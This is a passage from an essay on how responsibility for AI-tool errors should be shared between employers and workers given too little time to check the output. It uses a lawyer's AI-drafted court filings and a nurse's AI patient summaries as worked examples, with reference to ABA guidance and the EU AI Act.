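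Employers can reply that people have always answered for work done with tools they did not choose. An accountant uses the firm's software, and a manager signs reports by people she did not hire. A worker can correct or discard an AI draft before passing it on, and holding her responsible gives her a reason to do so. If the employer took the blame for every error, many people would stop checking.

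This reply works well for the choice of tool but less well for time. A worker who can correct a draft has the control that matters, as long as she has time to read it. If the employer sets a deadline too short for a proper check, it should answer for the errors a careful person would have missed in that time. To apply this fairly, the employer has to decide beforehand how long a reasonable check takes and allow for that in its targets.

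### When there is no time to check

Suppose a law firm requires a lawyer to draft court filings with AI and gives her half an hour to check each one. A filing cites 20 cases, and she needs four minutes to confirm that a case exists and supports the argument. Checking them all would take 80 minutes, but she has time for only seven. If the AI gets 2% of citations wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 13 unchecked citations is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%.

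The firm's best reply is that it can make the remaining checks faster. Software can confirm in seconds that every case exists, so the only errors left would be cases the AI has misdescribed. If those make up 0.5% of citations, the risk falls to about 6%. A lawyer who had to write the filing by hand in the same total time might do worse. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI partly supports the firm, because it makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task.

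But the firm cannot order her to file the document unchecked. Under the association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own, lawyers must meet their professional duties even when acting on someone else's orders. A junior can safely follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question, but whether a lawyer may cite unchecked cases is hardly debatable. In federal court, her signature also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry. She can use the tool as instructed and refuse to sign until someone has checked the document.

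She may also have to refuse to enter a client's information into an AI tool. The 2024 opinion requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before putting that information into a tool that learns from what users type. The firm cannot give that consent on the client's behalf.

A nurse is in a harder position, because a delay can harm the patient too. Suppose a hospital requires her to start each shift by reading AI summaries of six patients' records and allows her 30 minutes. Checking the summaries against the full records would take two hours, at 20 minutes a record.

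The hospital can reply that before the summaries arrived the nurse had the same five minutes and could only skim, and that a good summary is safer than a skim. Nurses also rely on laboratory results they cannot check. This is a strong reply if the hospital has tested the summaries as carefully as a laboratory tests its instruments. The nurse can answer that a summary may leave out an allergy without any sign that something is missing, and that a test on one ward may not apply to another. If a patient is harmed, the hospital may pay the damages, but the nurse could still lose her licence.

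She could reasonably use the summaries, look up allergies and doses in the record itself, and report in writing that she has no time to check more. She should refuse to give a drug she has a specific reason to doubt. She should also refuse to sign a statement that she has reviewed the full record, because it would be false.

European law will support the nurse if the tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act, as some clinical systems may. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to ensure that the people who oversee such a system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and five minutes a patient may not meet that standard. An employer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must also suspend its use, so the nurse's written report could oblige the hospital to act. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk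 systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. An ordinary drafting assistant like the lawyer's would usually fall outside these rules.

A hospital that believes checking each summary is unnecessary could have a senior clinician approve their use without checks and answer for that decision, much as a laboratory's director answers for its results. The hospital would then be responsible for the summary's accuracy, and the nurse for how she used it.
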